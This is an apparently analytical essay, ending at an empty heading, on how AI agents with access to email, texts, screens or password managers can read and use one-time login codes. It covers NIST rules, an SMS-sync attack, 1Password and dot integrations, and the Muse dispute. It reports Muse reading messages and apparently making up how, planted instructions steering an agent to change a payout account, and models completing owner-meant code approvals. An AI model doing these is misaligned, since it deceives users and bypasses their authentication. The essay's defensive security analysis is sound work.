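An agent with read-only access to an inbox can still read the one-time codes that arrive there. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, warns against letting Anthropic's Claude send emails without the user's approval. This is sensible advice, because an agent could send a rude reply to a customer or a private document to the wrong person. But a user who follows it might choose a read-only connector and assume her accounts are safe.

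An agent needs only read access to a mailbox to use a code sent there. It reads the digits and types them into a web page, which it has separate permission to use. Neither the email provider nor the website detects anything that breaks a rule. A reset link works the same way, since the agent only has to open it in a browser.

Circle, a company that offers digital-currency wallets for agents, emails its customers a code to log in to the wallet. It tells them to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in and do anything with the wallet, including changing its spending policies.

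A customer can set a limit on how much the agent may spend. According to Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions written for agents, changing or removing the limit triggers another emailed code, even in an open session, and the command waits for a human to enter it. The code is meant to stop the agent from raising its own limit, but an agent with read-only access to the inbox can get the code and raise the limit anyway.

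Companies differ on how to treat an agent's access to emailed codes. In an earlier version of its login page, Circle merely noted that an agent with access to the inbox could log in on the customer's behalf. Coinbase, which has a similar wallet, presents this as a convenience. Under Coinbase's instructions for agents, copied on skills.sh as *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet*, an agent with email access may log in by itself, and one without it should ask its human for the code.

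Read-only access still stops a misdirected agent from emailing the code to an attacker or deleting the alert that says someone has changed the password. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the channel for such alerts can delete them before the owner notices. With read-only access the alert stays in the inbox, though the user may find it too late. An agent that can read mail but has no browser or other way to pass information on can't use a code at all, but few people want an agent that can do little beyond summarising messages.

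A permission that covered ordinary mail but left out codes and links would help more. The usual read permission covers both, and Barraclough notes that the Nylas tool doesn't restrict which emails an agent can read, leaving that to whoever builds the agent.

### NIST's rule against email

NIST's guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, reject emailed codes as a second factor for reasons unrelated to AI agents. The guidelines cover out-of-band authentication, in which a service sends a secret through a separate channel from the one where the user is logging in. This second channel must end at a physical device that the user possesses and controls, such as a phone. The guidelines forbid email because someone might open the mailbox with only a password, intercept the message in transit or on a mail server, or reroute it, for instance by tampering with the internet's address system.

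The concern about passwords comes closest to applying to an agent. A mailbox, unlike a phone, is accessible from any computer to anyone with the right credentials. A connector creates the same weakness, since it lets software read the mail from a remote server without using any of the user's devices. Adding a second factor to the mailbox, the usual remedy for a weak password, doesn't keep the agent out, because the user already passed that check when she approved the connector.

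Interception and rerouting describe an agent's access less well. The agent reads the message after it has reached the right mailbox, so encrypting it in transit doesn't stop the agent from reading it. A forwarding rule does reroute mail and adds another server where someone could read it, but the user set it up on purpose. The guidelines address outsiders who get hold of a message, while here the user has given access to an agent that others may be able to steer.

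Another of their conditions fits the agent's situation better. The two channels may end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent carries information from one channel to the other when it reads a code in the mailbox and types it into the browser. The user did approve the connector, perhaps months ago, and she may have asked for the task. But Temoshok and colleagues want the secret carried across so that there is more assurance that the user is actively participating in the session, and a standing permission doesn't provide that. Approving the particular code would come much closer, provided that she knew what it was for.

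This argument rests on the condition's purpose, not its wording, because the condition was written for devices and an agent may run on a company's servers. It also has limited reach outside government. Wang and colleagues tested 33 two-factor sites, and 12 accept an emailed code as the second factor.

A service that follows the guidelines can still email codes that confirm an email address or recover an account. The ban doesn't apply to these codes because Temoshok and colleagues don't count them as authentication. Separate rules govern recovery, so an emailed recovery code alone may not be enough to open an account. Wang and colleagues found that email alone was enough at most of the sites they tested with two-factor login off.

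## Codes sent by text message

NIST's guidelines forbid emailed codes as a second factor but still allow texted ones, which go to a physical phone. A service sends the code to a phone number, and the mobile network delivers it to the phone with that number's SIM card. The service takes a correct code to mean that the account's owner has her phone.

The inference that whoever enters a texted code has the user's phone can fail in two ways. A criminal may persuade the phone company to move the user's number to his own SIM card, a fraud known as SIM swapping. Or the user may keep her number, but her messages also appear somewhere other than on her phone. NIST advises services to check for warning signs before texting a code, such as a new SIM or a recent change of carrier. These signs don't reveal an agent, because the SIM stays in the user's phone and the agent reads the message there or reads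 a copy.

NIST also advises that phones not display codes while locked, so that someone has to enter a PIN or use a fingerprint to see them. A copy of the code on a laptop can appear even when the phone is locked.

### How texts reach an agent

An iPhone can forward its texts to the Messages app on the owner's Mac. The Mac stores them in a database file, together with old conversations. An agent that can read this file can read a code sent by text without using the phone or opening the Messages app.

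Computers can also show a phone's notifications. Microsoft's Phone Link does this on Windows, and Macs can do it for iPhones. A text with a code is short enough to fit in the notification, so an agent that works from screenshots may capture the code when the notification appears.

A web client, such as the one for Google Messages, shows texts in a browser that the user has paired with her phone. An agent working in that browser can open the page and read the texts, much as it can read email in a logged-in webmail tab. The computer's operating system doesn't prompt the user for permission to read messages, since it treats the page like any other website.

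On an Android phone, an agent with permission to use the accessibility interface can open the messaging app and read what is on the screen. Assistive apps use this interface to read text aloud to blind users and press buttons for people who can't use a touchscreen. Android has a separate permission for reading notifications, which smartwatch apps use to show them on the watch.

Suppose the marketplace texts its codes to the seller's phone, which forwards her texts to the Mac where her agent runs. The agent clicks "change payout account", reads the code on the Mac and enters it. The code is meant to check that whoever requests the change has the phone, but the agent passes this check without anyone touching the phone.

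Wang and colleagues found sites where access to texts alone is enough to get into an account, so on those sites the agent wouldn't need a password or an open session.

### The attack by Konoth and colleagues

Researchers described this weakness long before people had personal agents. In *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication*, Konoth, van der Veen and Bos (2017) showed that synchronisation between phones and computers could undo the protection of texted codes. They presented the work at a conference in February 2016. Many people then banked on a computer and received codes on a phone, which relied on malware on the computer having no access to the phone.

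The attack starts with malware in the victim's browser, which can steal her password and alter the pages she sees. SecurityWeek's *Two-Factor Authentication Bypassed in Simple Attacks* reports that the researchers demonstrated practical attacks on both Android and iOS. On Android, the attack works as follows:

1. The victim is logged in to her Google account in the infected browser.
2. The malware uses that session to order an app from Google's app store for her phone. It accepts the app's permissions in the browser, including permission to read texts.
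3. The phone installs the app, which the attacker wrote.
4. The malware starts a bank transfer. The bank texts a code to the phone, and once the app is running, it passes the code to the attacker.

Malware can steal an iPhone user's texted codes without an app being installed on the phone. If the victim forwards her texts to an infected Mac, the malware can read the codes from the Mac's Messages database.

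Assuming that the computer is already infected is fair, because banks texted codes to phones largely to protect customers with infected computers. If the code can be read on the same computer, it doesn't provide that protection.

VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, found the weakness in 2014, alerted Google and demonstrated it to banks in February 2015. The researchers told the news site Softpedia that the best remedy was to ask for an app's permissions on the phone instead of in the browser.

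Google had already started to do this with Android 6, released in 2015, which introduced permission requests that appear on the phone when an app first needs access. In 2019, Google's app store began enforcing a rule that only messaging apps and a few other kinds may ask to read texts. A browser can still install an app on a phone remotely, but this no longer gives the app access to texts. Apple closed the other route in 2018, when macOS began blocking apps from the Messages database unless they had a permission called Full Disk Access. Both companies kept synchronisation, which many people find useful.

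These fixes work by asking the user for permission. That is a good defence against malware, since users have no reason to let an unfamiliar app read their texts. But a user who wants an agent to answer messages or keep track of appointments does have a reason to grant permission. The agent then has the access that the fixes denied to malware, so an attacker can try to steer it with planted text instead of infecting the user's computer, though this is less reliable than malware.

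### The dispute over Muse for Mac

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs in a private virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, and a separate system called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse can also work on the user's own devices through its phone and Mac apps.

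At the end of September, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac without permission. Aten said Full Disk Access was off at the time, according to *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, denied it, saying that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI lab, said the user must first grant Full Disk Access and confirm it in the Mac's settings, after which Muse restarts. The options for how much access Muse has to Messages are greyed out until Full Disk Access is on. Singleton argued that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around the Mac's protections.

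*Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes an independent test that supports much of this. Reece added test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's restrictive "sandbox". The code could not open the Messages database without Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, an app that can have that permission. The Mac displayed a request for approval, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

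Muse first told Aten that it had read his notifications, but Reece believes Muse made that up. An agent's description of how it got information is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

In November, Reuters found a route that Reece had not tested. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports tests that Reuters ran with staff from the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit. On an Apple laptop, Muse read Signal messages using the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools. It bypassed Meta's connector and relied on permissions the user had granted during setup.

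Stone's reply therefore seems too broad. Full Disk Access protects the database file, but an agent that reads the screen doesn't need the file. The testers used Signal, not Apple's Messages, but an open Messages conversation would presumably be just as visible. The test doesn't show that Muse read Aten's messages by reading the screen, and how it happened remains unclear.

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and told Paul that Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. That may be literally true, but a user who lets Muse operate her Mac may not realise that this also lets it read her texts.

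Both sides agree that Muse can read messages once Full Disk Access and Muse's connector setting are on. If the Mac receives texts from an iPhone, those messages include login codes, which the agent can then use. Full Disk Access also covers much more than texts. It has long included the files of Apple's Mail app and Safari browser, so a user who grants it for her messages may expose emailed codes too. Muse's connector setting is narrower, but Meta's software enforces it, not the Mac.

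### Whether phones and computers trust an installed agent

Android and Apple's systems treat user-installed agents differently, and Android's treatment depends on which permission the agent uses.

Since Android 15, released in 2024, Android has kept most apps with permission to read notifications from seeing the one-time codes in them. The exceptions include apps that run smartwatches and some software that comes with the phone. Android treats an ordinary agent from the app store as untrusted, so it hides the codes from the agent even if the user has given it access to her notifications.

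Reuters reported that a Meta employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and the testers then got Muse to read Signal messages that way. These tests don't show whether Muse could have read a texted code, because the messages were ordinary conversations and Android hides only what it recognises as a code. Android's protection can miss a code in an unusual format, and phones with older versions of Android don't have it.

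Hiding codes in notifications doesn't stop an agent with accessibility access from reading them in the messaging app. Android can't hide codes from every accessibility service, because blind users need their screen readers to read them aloud. Since Android 14, app developers have been able to restrict sensitive parts of the screen to services that declare themselves tools for disabled people. Unless the messaging app does this, the agent can read the code once the user has turned on accessibility access.

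The iPhone is stricter, since Apple gives other apps no general permission to read the owner's texts. The iPhone treats an installed agent as untrusted, and the owner can't change that. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that the requests that got Muse to read Signal messages on Android and the Mac failed on an iPhone. Moren (2026) points out in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* that an iPhone app can't reach certain parts of the system even with every available permission. But if the owner forwards her texts to a Mac, the iPhone's restrictions don't protect the codes there.

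On a Mac, the user decides what an agent can access, but has had only coarse control. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) describes a single setting in macOS 27.2 that lets an app send email, record the screen and "control any app on your Mac". A user who grants an agent this permission trusts it with nearly everything the user can see.

Apple is giving users finer control over what apps can access. In a notice to developers from around the start of October, quoted by Moren, Apple promised to require "very explicit user action" before an app gets Full Disk Access, because the risks will grow as agents become more capable. In mid-November, Apple told developers how the settings would change in macOS 27.3, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026). Hackett explains that the new version splits the single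 setting in two. One part is for assistive technology, and developers need Apple's authorisation to use it. The other is for automation tools, and lets the user choose which apps a tool may access, for example Mail but not Messages.

A later version, macOS 27.3, adds Private Folders, which let an app ask for particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). It was still in beta on 4 December.

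With these changes, a user could let an agent work on her Mac without letting it read her texts, which the all-or-nothing setting made difficult. She would still have to remember every place where the texts appear. Blocking access to Messages doesn't help if the agent is allowed to use a browser that is paired with her phone's texts. A screenshot of a permitted app might also capture a notification banner.

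### NIST's restricted status

NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network, by text or voice call, as "restricted". They are currently the only method in this category. A service that follows the guidelines may still use them, but it must first assess and accept the risks and acknowledge that they will probably increase. If it judges the risk to anyone involved to be unacceptable, it must use another method. NIST also requires the service to:

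- offer users at least one unrestricted alternative that is strong enough for the same login;
- give them meaningful notice of the risks and the alternatives;
- cover any additional risks to users and to the organisations that rely on the login in its risk assessment;
- plan how it will move to another method if NIST stops accepting texted codes.

Registering a new phone number counts as adding a new means of authentication, so the service can't treat it as a routine change of contact details. Otherwise an intruder with an open session could redirect all future codes to his own phone.

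The restriction concerns the telephone network and does little about software that reads messages after they arrive. If a service sends codes as notifications from its own encrypted app instead of by text, the codes no longer pass through the telephone network. The restriction then no longer applies, and a criminal who takes over the phone number doesn't receive the codes. But an agent that can read the phone's screen could still read them. Similarly, Muse could read Signal messages, which are encrypted from sender to recipient, because it had access at the recipient's end.

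The duty to give notice could help more with agents. When users choose texted codes, a service could warn them that an agent with access to their messages can use those codes. NIST doesn't specifically require such a warning, and a bank or shop is free to ignore NIST's guidelines. The duty to offer an alternative helps only if the agent can't also reach the alternative. An authenticator app avoids both the telephone network and the message store, but an agent can still get its codes if it can read the app's screen or obtain the seed.

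## Authenticator codes kept in a password manager

An intercepted authenticator code soon expires, but a copied seed keeps producing valid codes, and the owner gets no sign that it was copied. How well the codes protect her therefore depends on where she keeps the seed.

Users copy their seeds surprisingly often. Trail of Bits, a security company, warns developers in *Getting 2FA Right in 2019* (2019) that even very technical users screenshot the QR code that contains the seed and leave the image in the Downloads folder. Others scan the same QR code into several apps, or choose an app that lets them export its seeds. An agent asked to tidy the Downloads folder could find such a screenshot, read the seed and compute codes with a short program.

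Some people make the copy on purpose. In *Tip*, a post for security professionals, Stevens describes saving the QR image in his password manager so that he can set up a new phone if he loses the old one.

A password manager keeps a user's logins in an encrypted store (a vault) and fills them into login pages. Many can also hold the seeds and compute the codes from them. 1Password, this section's main example, added this feature in 2015. The user saves the seed in the same vault entry as the password, and the manager then fills in both the password and the code. The entry synchronises to all her devices. A reply in *Question on using 1Password as my two-factor app*, a thread on the company's forum, confirms that a code stored this way is not tied to her iPhone.

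In an account access graph, getting into an account requires both the vault and the phone if the authenticator seed is in an app on a separate phone. Moving the seed into the vault removes the need for the phone, so access to the vault is enough to get into the account.

### Whether the code is still a second factor

When 1Password added support for authenticator codes, it said that a code generated from the same vault as the password is one-time but not a second factor. The announcement, *TOTP support comes to 1Password* (Goldberg, 2015), distinguishes these two properties, which people often confuse. A code is one-time if someone who captures it can't use it again later. It is a second factor only if the seed is stored separately from the password.

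In Goldberg's example, a dog named Molly joins a fake Wi-Fi network at an airport. The neighbour's cat runs the network, strips the encryption from her connection and records her password for later. If the site also asks for a code, the recorded login is useless by the time the cat tries it. But the cat could still get in by passing the password and code to the real site immediately.

Goldberg considered a second factor real only if the device that holds the seed never holds the password. An authenticator app on a phone fails this test if the user also logs in to the site on that phone. Goldberg thought keeping the two on separate devices was worth the trouble in only a few special cases, and that a specialised device would probably suit those better than a phone.

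Eight years later, Barker (2023), in *1Password and 2FA*, used the same point to defend keeping passwords and codes together. A user whose password manager and authenticator app are on one phone has two-step verification, not two-factor authentication, and moving the seed into the vault doesn't change that. The code still stops someone who has only her password for the site. Barker concedes that a separate app might help if an attacker had everything needed to open the user's vault on another computer but didn't control the user's own device. Barker considers this very unlikely, because the attacker would need both the user's account password and her Secret Key, which 1Password requires the first time she signs in on a new device.

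Critics worry that someone who breaks into the vault will get both the password and the codes. ToniMaroni (2023), a customer, called the feature dangerous on 1Password's forum because if one factor leaks, so does the other. A reader commenting on iPhone J.D.'s *Using 1Password for websites with two-factor authentication* pointed out that a hacked vault is useless to the hacker if the codes come from a device that only the owner has. In *Feature Request*, mrdlcastle called an entry with both secrets a "single point of failure" and asked 1Password to require an extra authentication check before revealing a code. A moderator passed the request to the developers.

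Defenders also argue that keeping codes in a password manager gets more people to use them. According to CIO's *1Password's update highlights the difference between two-step and two-factor verification*, some people who would otherwise skip codes as too much fuss will turn them on if the password manager handles them.

#### Comparing the three arrangements

Defenders and critics are partly answering different questions. Defenders compare keeping a code in the vault with having no code, while critics compare it with keeping the code elsewhere. Invented numbers can illustrate both comparisons. Let v = 0.002 be the yearly probability that an attacker opens the vault, p the probability that the password leaks some other way, and q = 0.03 the probability that the attacker gets a code without the vault. Assume these events are independent.

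| Arrangement | Formula | Takeover risk if p = 0.02 | Takeover risk if p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | v + (1 − v)p | 0.0220 | 0.0040 |
| Seed in the vault | v + (1 − v)pq | 0.0026 | 0.0021 |
| Seed elsewhere | (v + (1 − v)p)q | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

The earlier formula for an agent that reaches both factors also applies to a seed stored in the vault, with the vault replacing the agent. With p = 0.02, using a code from the vault removes most of the risk, which supports Barker, but keeping the seed elsewhere cuts the remaining risk to about a quarter of its size, as the critics' position would suggest.

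The last column is for someone whose passwords are all strong and unique, which a password manager makes easy. Her passwords rarely leak, so most of her risk comes from the vault, and a code stored there only halves the total. Goldberg similarly wrote that these codes are of limited use to 1Password's customers. Barker could object that the calculation treats the vault and the phone as independent, when malware on a phone that holds both the vault and the codes would get both.

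#### How safe the vault is

The debate therefore depends heavily on v. An attack on 1Password in November 2026 tested part of it. 1Password (2026) reported that an attacker had taken over an employee's GitHub account, copied source code and put malicious code on the company's servers, which downloaded the names, email addresses and other account records of some customers. The company said the attacker had no access to the contents of customers' vaults, which are encrypted with keys that only the customers hold. *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* (Hanson, 2026) noted that the company had not said how many customers were affected or how the attacker got into the employee's account.

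This supports the claim that breaking into the servers is not enough to open a vault. But the attacker also got into the system that builds and releases 1Password's software, and a tampered app could read a vault as soon as its owner unlocked it. 1Password says its apps and browser extensions were not affected.

The stolen records included tokens from some of the emailed links that customers use to recover an account. A token works only with a company login or a code sent to the customer's email address. After the attack, 1Password lengthened this code from six digits to ten letters and digits, which makes guessing it practically impossible. But the link and the code go to the same mailbox. An agent that can read the customer's email during a recovery could presumably collect both, and the vault contains the customer's other passwords and seeds.

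Stevens suggests that people who dislike keeping everything in one place use two password managers with different master passwords, one for passwords and one for seeds. This restores the separation only if the user doesn't connect the same agent to both.

### Seeing a code and using it

An agent sees a code when its language model receives the digits, as text or in a screenshot. It uses a code when the code gets it past a check, even if the model never received the digits. An agent that finds a code in an email and types it into a page does both.

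H Company's request_otp tool gives the agent the code from an email or text message. If the authenticator seed is in a connected 1Password vault, another tool, fill_secret_at, enters the code into the page without adding it to the model's context, the text the model works from.

Keeping a secret out of the agent's context matters because the agent may repeat anything in it. The secret could end up in a log or in the agent's long-term memory, or planted text could lead the agent to type it into an attacker's form. Hiding the code matters much less than hiding the password or the seed, because a leaked code soon expires, while a leaked password or seed works until someone replaces it.

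Some tools show secrets to the agent. OpenClaw's *1Password secrets broker* lets an agent read selected fields from a vault. TechStackups found that an agent connected to Bitwarden, another password manager, still handles the raw password.

### How a password manager logs an agent in

On 16 July 2026, *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) announced an integration that lets Anthropic's Claude log in to websites without seeing the password or the one-time code. It works on Macs. When the user first connects the two apps, 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature to confirm that it comes from Anthropic.

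Suppose the marketplace seller keeps her password and seed in 1Password and asks Claude to look up this week's sales. According to 1Password, the login then works like this:

1. Claude takes control of a browser tab, and 1Password's browser extension removes its own buttons and suggestions from the page so that Claude can't click them. 1Password calls this Agentic Mode.
2. At the login page, Claude asks 1Password for access to the marketplace account. It can add a short reason. The request carries cryptographic proof of which agent session it comes from.
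3. The 1Password app shows the seller the request and a matching login. She can approve it, choose another login or refuse, and she confirms her choice with her fingerprint.
4. The app sends the login in encrypted form to the browser extension, which holds it in memory and never writes it to disk.
5. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page belongs to a website saved with the login, fills in the password and code, and submits the form.
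6. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields. Only then does Claude start reading the page again. 1Password tells it whether the submission worked, but not what the extension typed.

Claude learns the vault entry's name, username and saved websites, but Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says the password and code never enter Claude's context or memory, or Anthropic's systems.

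This promise depends partly on the agent's own software. The password is briefly in the page, where a program that controls the browser could read it, so Claude has to stop reading the page during that time. Developers who connect their own agents to 1Password through Browser Use's cloud browsers must handle this themselves, by pausing the agent and blocking screenshots and other reading of the tab until the fill is over. In another set-up, Browser Use's software types the values, and the company warns that the agent can read them through its browser tools once they are in the page. A password read this way can still be used after the login, unlike a code that the site has already accepted.

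Agentic Mode hides the extension only in the tab that the agent controls, so it presumably wouldn't stop an agent that operates the whole computer from opening an unlocked 1Password app in another window.

#### Muse and other agents

On 22 October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends this approach to other companies' products, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and the Grok Bot. According to the company's product page, the Muse integration would roll out within days. When Muse reaches a login page, it requests the login from 1Password, the user approves the request on her own device, and 1Password fills the form.

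The integration covers only the logins that Muse requests through it. It doesn't remove permissions that the user gave Muse earlier, such as access to her messages. So if a website texts its codes, Muse can read the code on the Mac even though 1Password hides the password. 1Password keeps only the credentials in the vault from Muse, though the user may believe that Muse never sees any of her credentials.

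### What an approval covers

H Company's vault tool has no approval step for individual logins. A developer gives the company a token for a service account (a 1Password login meant for software instead of a person) and connects the vault to the agent's cloud browser. The agent can then have the login filled in on any page that matches a vault entry. It can't choose an entry by name, because H Company's software selects the entry from the page's address.

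This matching is a strong defence against fake websites. A person in a hurry may not notice one wrong letter in an address, but the software will find no matching entry and fill in nothing. It also accepts subdomains, so a login saved for a company's main address works at the company's other addresses that end the same way. That could be a problem if the company lets customers publish pages on its subdomains, since an attacker's page there would match too.

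The products differ in how long an approval lasts and whether they ask for one at all.

| Set-up | Approval of a login | Where the login works | How long the access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | The user approves each request | Websites saved with the login | Until the agent session ends, at most nine hours |
| Browser Use, for developers with their own agents | The user approves once | The approved website | 30 days |
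| Browser Use with a service account | None after set-up | Websites saved with the login, or a list the developer chooses | One run of the agent |
| H Company | None after set-up | Websites saved with the login, and their subdomains | While the vault is connected to the browser |

For Muse and the other new integrations, 1Password says only that the frequency of approval requests may vary.

The approval step stops an attacker who misdirects Claude at two in the morning from getting it into an account, because the user must first touch a fingerprint sensor. But it is also inconvenient for anyone who wants work done overnight. Copes notes in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* that 1Password deliberately left out an unattended mode. Service accounts exist for unattended use, and Browser Use advertises its version as ["zero-touch login"](Browser Use).

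A service account can also expose more than its owner intends. Browser Use makes every supported field in the chosen vault available during the agent's run, including answers to security questions, which it reads from any custom text fields in a login entry. Recovery codes saved in such a field are therefore exposed too. The company recommends a separate vault with only the accounts the agent needs.

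### After the login

Hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent does in the account. 1Password lists among its accepted risks that only the agent's own safeguards govern its behaviour once it is logged in. Travis Media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?* praises the integration's password handling but likewise concludes that the real risk is what the agent does after logging in.

Suppose the seller approves the login so that Claude can look up her sales, but a message in her marketplace account contains a planted instruction to change the payout account. The approval prompt accurately showed the website and the reason for the request, but it could not include the planted instruction because Claude had not read it yet.

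The marketplace would then require a code before changing the payout account. If it texts or emails the code, 1Password's protections don't apply. If the code comes from the seed in the vault, the outcome depends on whether 1Password prompts the seller again. Copes writes that every fill needs a human tap, which would give her a chance to stop the change. But 1Password describes an approval as releasing the login to the agent session until the session ends. If that includes a second fill, Claude could pass the step-up check without a new prompt. Even if she got a new prompt, it would show a request to use her marketplace login, much like the one she had just approved, and not the new account number.

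In the access graph, requiring the user's approval (U) changes the agent's route into the account from G to G AND U at login. Once the session is open, the route is G again for everything that doesn't need another check.

The session can also outlast the approval. 1Password deletes its temporary copy of the login after nine hours at most, but this doesn't log anyone out of the website. The session cookie stays valid until the website ends the session, which may be weeks later. If the agent's browser keeps its cookies, the agent can return to the account the next day without going through 1Password, so the user sees no prompt. To end the agent's access, the user has to log out of the website or end the session in the account's settings.

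## Entering a code on the user's behalf

When 1Password fills in a code for Claude, the user has approved the login and the agent never sees the code. Some personal agents now fetch emailed codes from the user's mailbox and submit them directly. This is called delegated code entry if the user has permitted it.

The user can approve codes one at a time or permit all of them in advance. For a single code, the agent tells her that a site has emailed one, she agrees, and the permission ends when the agent has used it. If she has permitted all codes, the agent doesn't ask. In an account access graph, the agent's route into the account requires G AND U if it asks every time, where U is the user's approval, and only G if it has standing permission.

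Many users will have done neither. They connected a mailbox so that the agent could find a hotel booking, and never thought about codes. An agent that uses a code then has access to it but no permission to use it, so this isn't delegated code entry, even though the service receives the same digits.

It can still be hard to say what such a user would have wanted. If she asks the agent to change her hotel booking and the hotel's site emails a login code, she may well be glad that the agent enters it. A human assistant would probably assume so. That would be a bad assumption if the code confirmed a new recovery phone number, which the errand doesn't require. An agent focused on finishing its task may not make this distinction. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that most of the ten models they tested with inbox access completed an emailed-code approval meant for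 the owner in at least one run.

### Dot and Grok Bot

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are always on, and each has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). They keep working on a project between conversations (OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*).

On 8 November 2026, James Sun of OpenAI's product team announced that a dot can use login codes sent to a connected mailbox. 字母榜 reports that the user gets a prompt and can allow this once or let the dot fill in codes automatically from then on. The user may still have to take over when a site texts a code or shows a picture puzzle.

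Users soon asked whether "always" could apply to one site and one account instead of every login. Suppose a user is changing a restaurant reservation and chooses "always" because the prompts annoy her. If the permission covers every site, the dot can now also enter codes from her bank, her doctor's surgery and any account she opens later. If it covered only the restaurant site, she would need to tap once more at each new site. According to 字母榜, Sun replied that the team was "working on it", but this seems to have been a reply to a different request, for a link to password managers.

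That link arrived on 2 December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot can use logins from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone. The user approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

OpenAI has a setting that controls, site by site, which websites the dot may open. With "Always ask", the dot needs permission before it opens each new site, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow". This partly answers the users' question, since a dot can't enter a code on a site it can't open. But a user who lets the dot open her bank's site to look up branch hours has not necessarily agreed to let it log in there.

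OpenAI also requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. If this works, a dot may enter a login code but can't complete a transfer. The rule depends on OpenAI's software recognising such an action, and the bank can't check that it did. Changing the marketplace seller's payout account moves no money at the time, but it determines where all her later earnings go. The email containing the code often doesn't help identify the action either, because many services use the same wording for login and step-up codes.

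Xcelcor also passes on OpenAI's advice never to paste passwords or security codes into the chat. This keeps them out of the conversation, but a dot with permission to use emailed codes can get past the check without anyone pasting a code.

xAI's Grok Bot reads login codes from connected Gmail and Outlook accounts. Since October it can also have an address of its own, ending in @mail.grokbot.com, which it can use to sign up for services (Hall (2026), in *Grok Bot just got its own email address*). Codes sent there open only accounts that the bot created, so this mailbox doesn't bring the user's existing accounts within its reach. One user had the bot sign up for three AI services this way. Perplexity accepted it. ChatGPT did too, but the new account stopped working within half an hour, for reasons nobody has explained. The third attempt, at Claude, failed.

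*Grok Bot Can Now Read and Send Messages on Your Mac* (Quintet, 2026) describes how xAI gave the bot access to Messages, Mail and other apps on the Mac in November, with a separate permission for each app. A user can allow Mail and refuse Messages. But if she allows Messages so that the bot can answer her friends, it can presumably also read any texted codes that reach the Mac. Meta, by contrast, had launched Muse with an email connector that filtered out codes and login links.

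### The case for delegation

The simplest argument for letting an agent enter the code is that the account belongs to the user. People often let others act for them. For example, a bookkeeper files a client's tax return, or a daughter pays her father's bills. A user may normally ask someone else to do what she may do herself, and it isn't obvious why software should be different.

Tasks stall when an agent can't log in or enter codes for the user. Until late August 2026, ChatGPT Work stopped at login screens and handed control back to the user, according to The News International's *ChatGPT Work can log into websites to complete tasks for you* (2026). In September, a user who had asked a dot to deal with travel arrangements had to enter an emailed code himself, even though the dot had access to his mailbox.

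Stalls matter more for an agent that works while its user is doing something else. If a code expires after ten minutes and the user checks her phone once an hour, she has a one in six chance of seeing the agent's request in time. The agent can ask for another code, but she will probably miss that one too, and sites limit how many they send.

Some people also find codes hard to enter. A six-digit number that disappears after 30 seconds is a nuisance to most users, and someone with a tremor or poor short-term memory may be unable to enter it in time. Under the web's accessibility guidelines, WCAG 2.2, sites should not make users copy out a code by hand unless another method is available or a tool, such as a password manager, can help.

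If agents can't enter codes, some users will turn the codes off, which is less safe than letting an agent enter them. A code that the agent can read protects an account less than one that only the user can read, but it still stops strangers with stolen passwords. In the illustrative calculation earlier, it cut the yearly risk of a takeover from about 3% to about 1%.

### The service's objections

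The service sends the code to get some sign that the user is present. When an agent enters it, the service records that the account holder passed the check. That record is misleading even if everyone acted honestly, and it may later serve as evidence in a dispute. The user can waive protection that exists for her own benefit, but a bank also relies on the check to limit the losses it has to refund.

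The service also cannot tell whether an agent has permission. It can receive the same cookie and six digits from a dot whose user tapped "once", a dot acting on a standing permission, or an agent following text an attacker planted. The bank does not see the user's tap, which is visible to OpenAI.

Many codes come with a warning not to share them with anyone. Companies added it because of callers who pretend to be from the bank. The user's own agent is not such a caller, but making an exception for it would weaken a rule that is easy to remember and apply under pressure. It is much harder to follow a rule that allows sharing a code only with the agent, and only when it asks in the right window. A fraudster can imitate the agent, and every legitimate request for a code makes the next fraudulent one look a little more normal.

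The strength of these objections depends on who would bear the loss from a mistake. The user's wish seems decisive at a newspaper site, where the worst outcome is a cancelled subscription. But she is risking other people's money as well as her own when the account is at a bank that must refund stolen money, or when she shares it with a spouse or an employer.

### Financial aggregators

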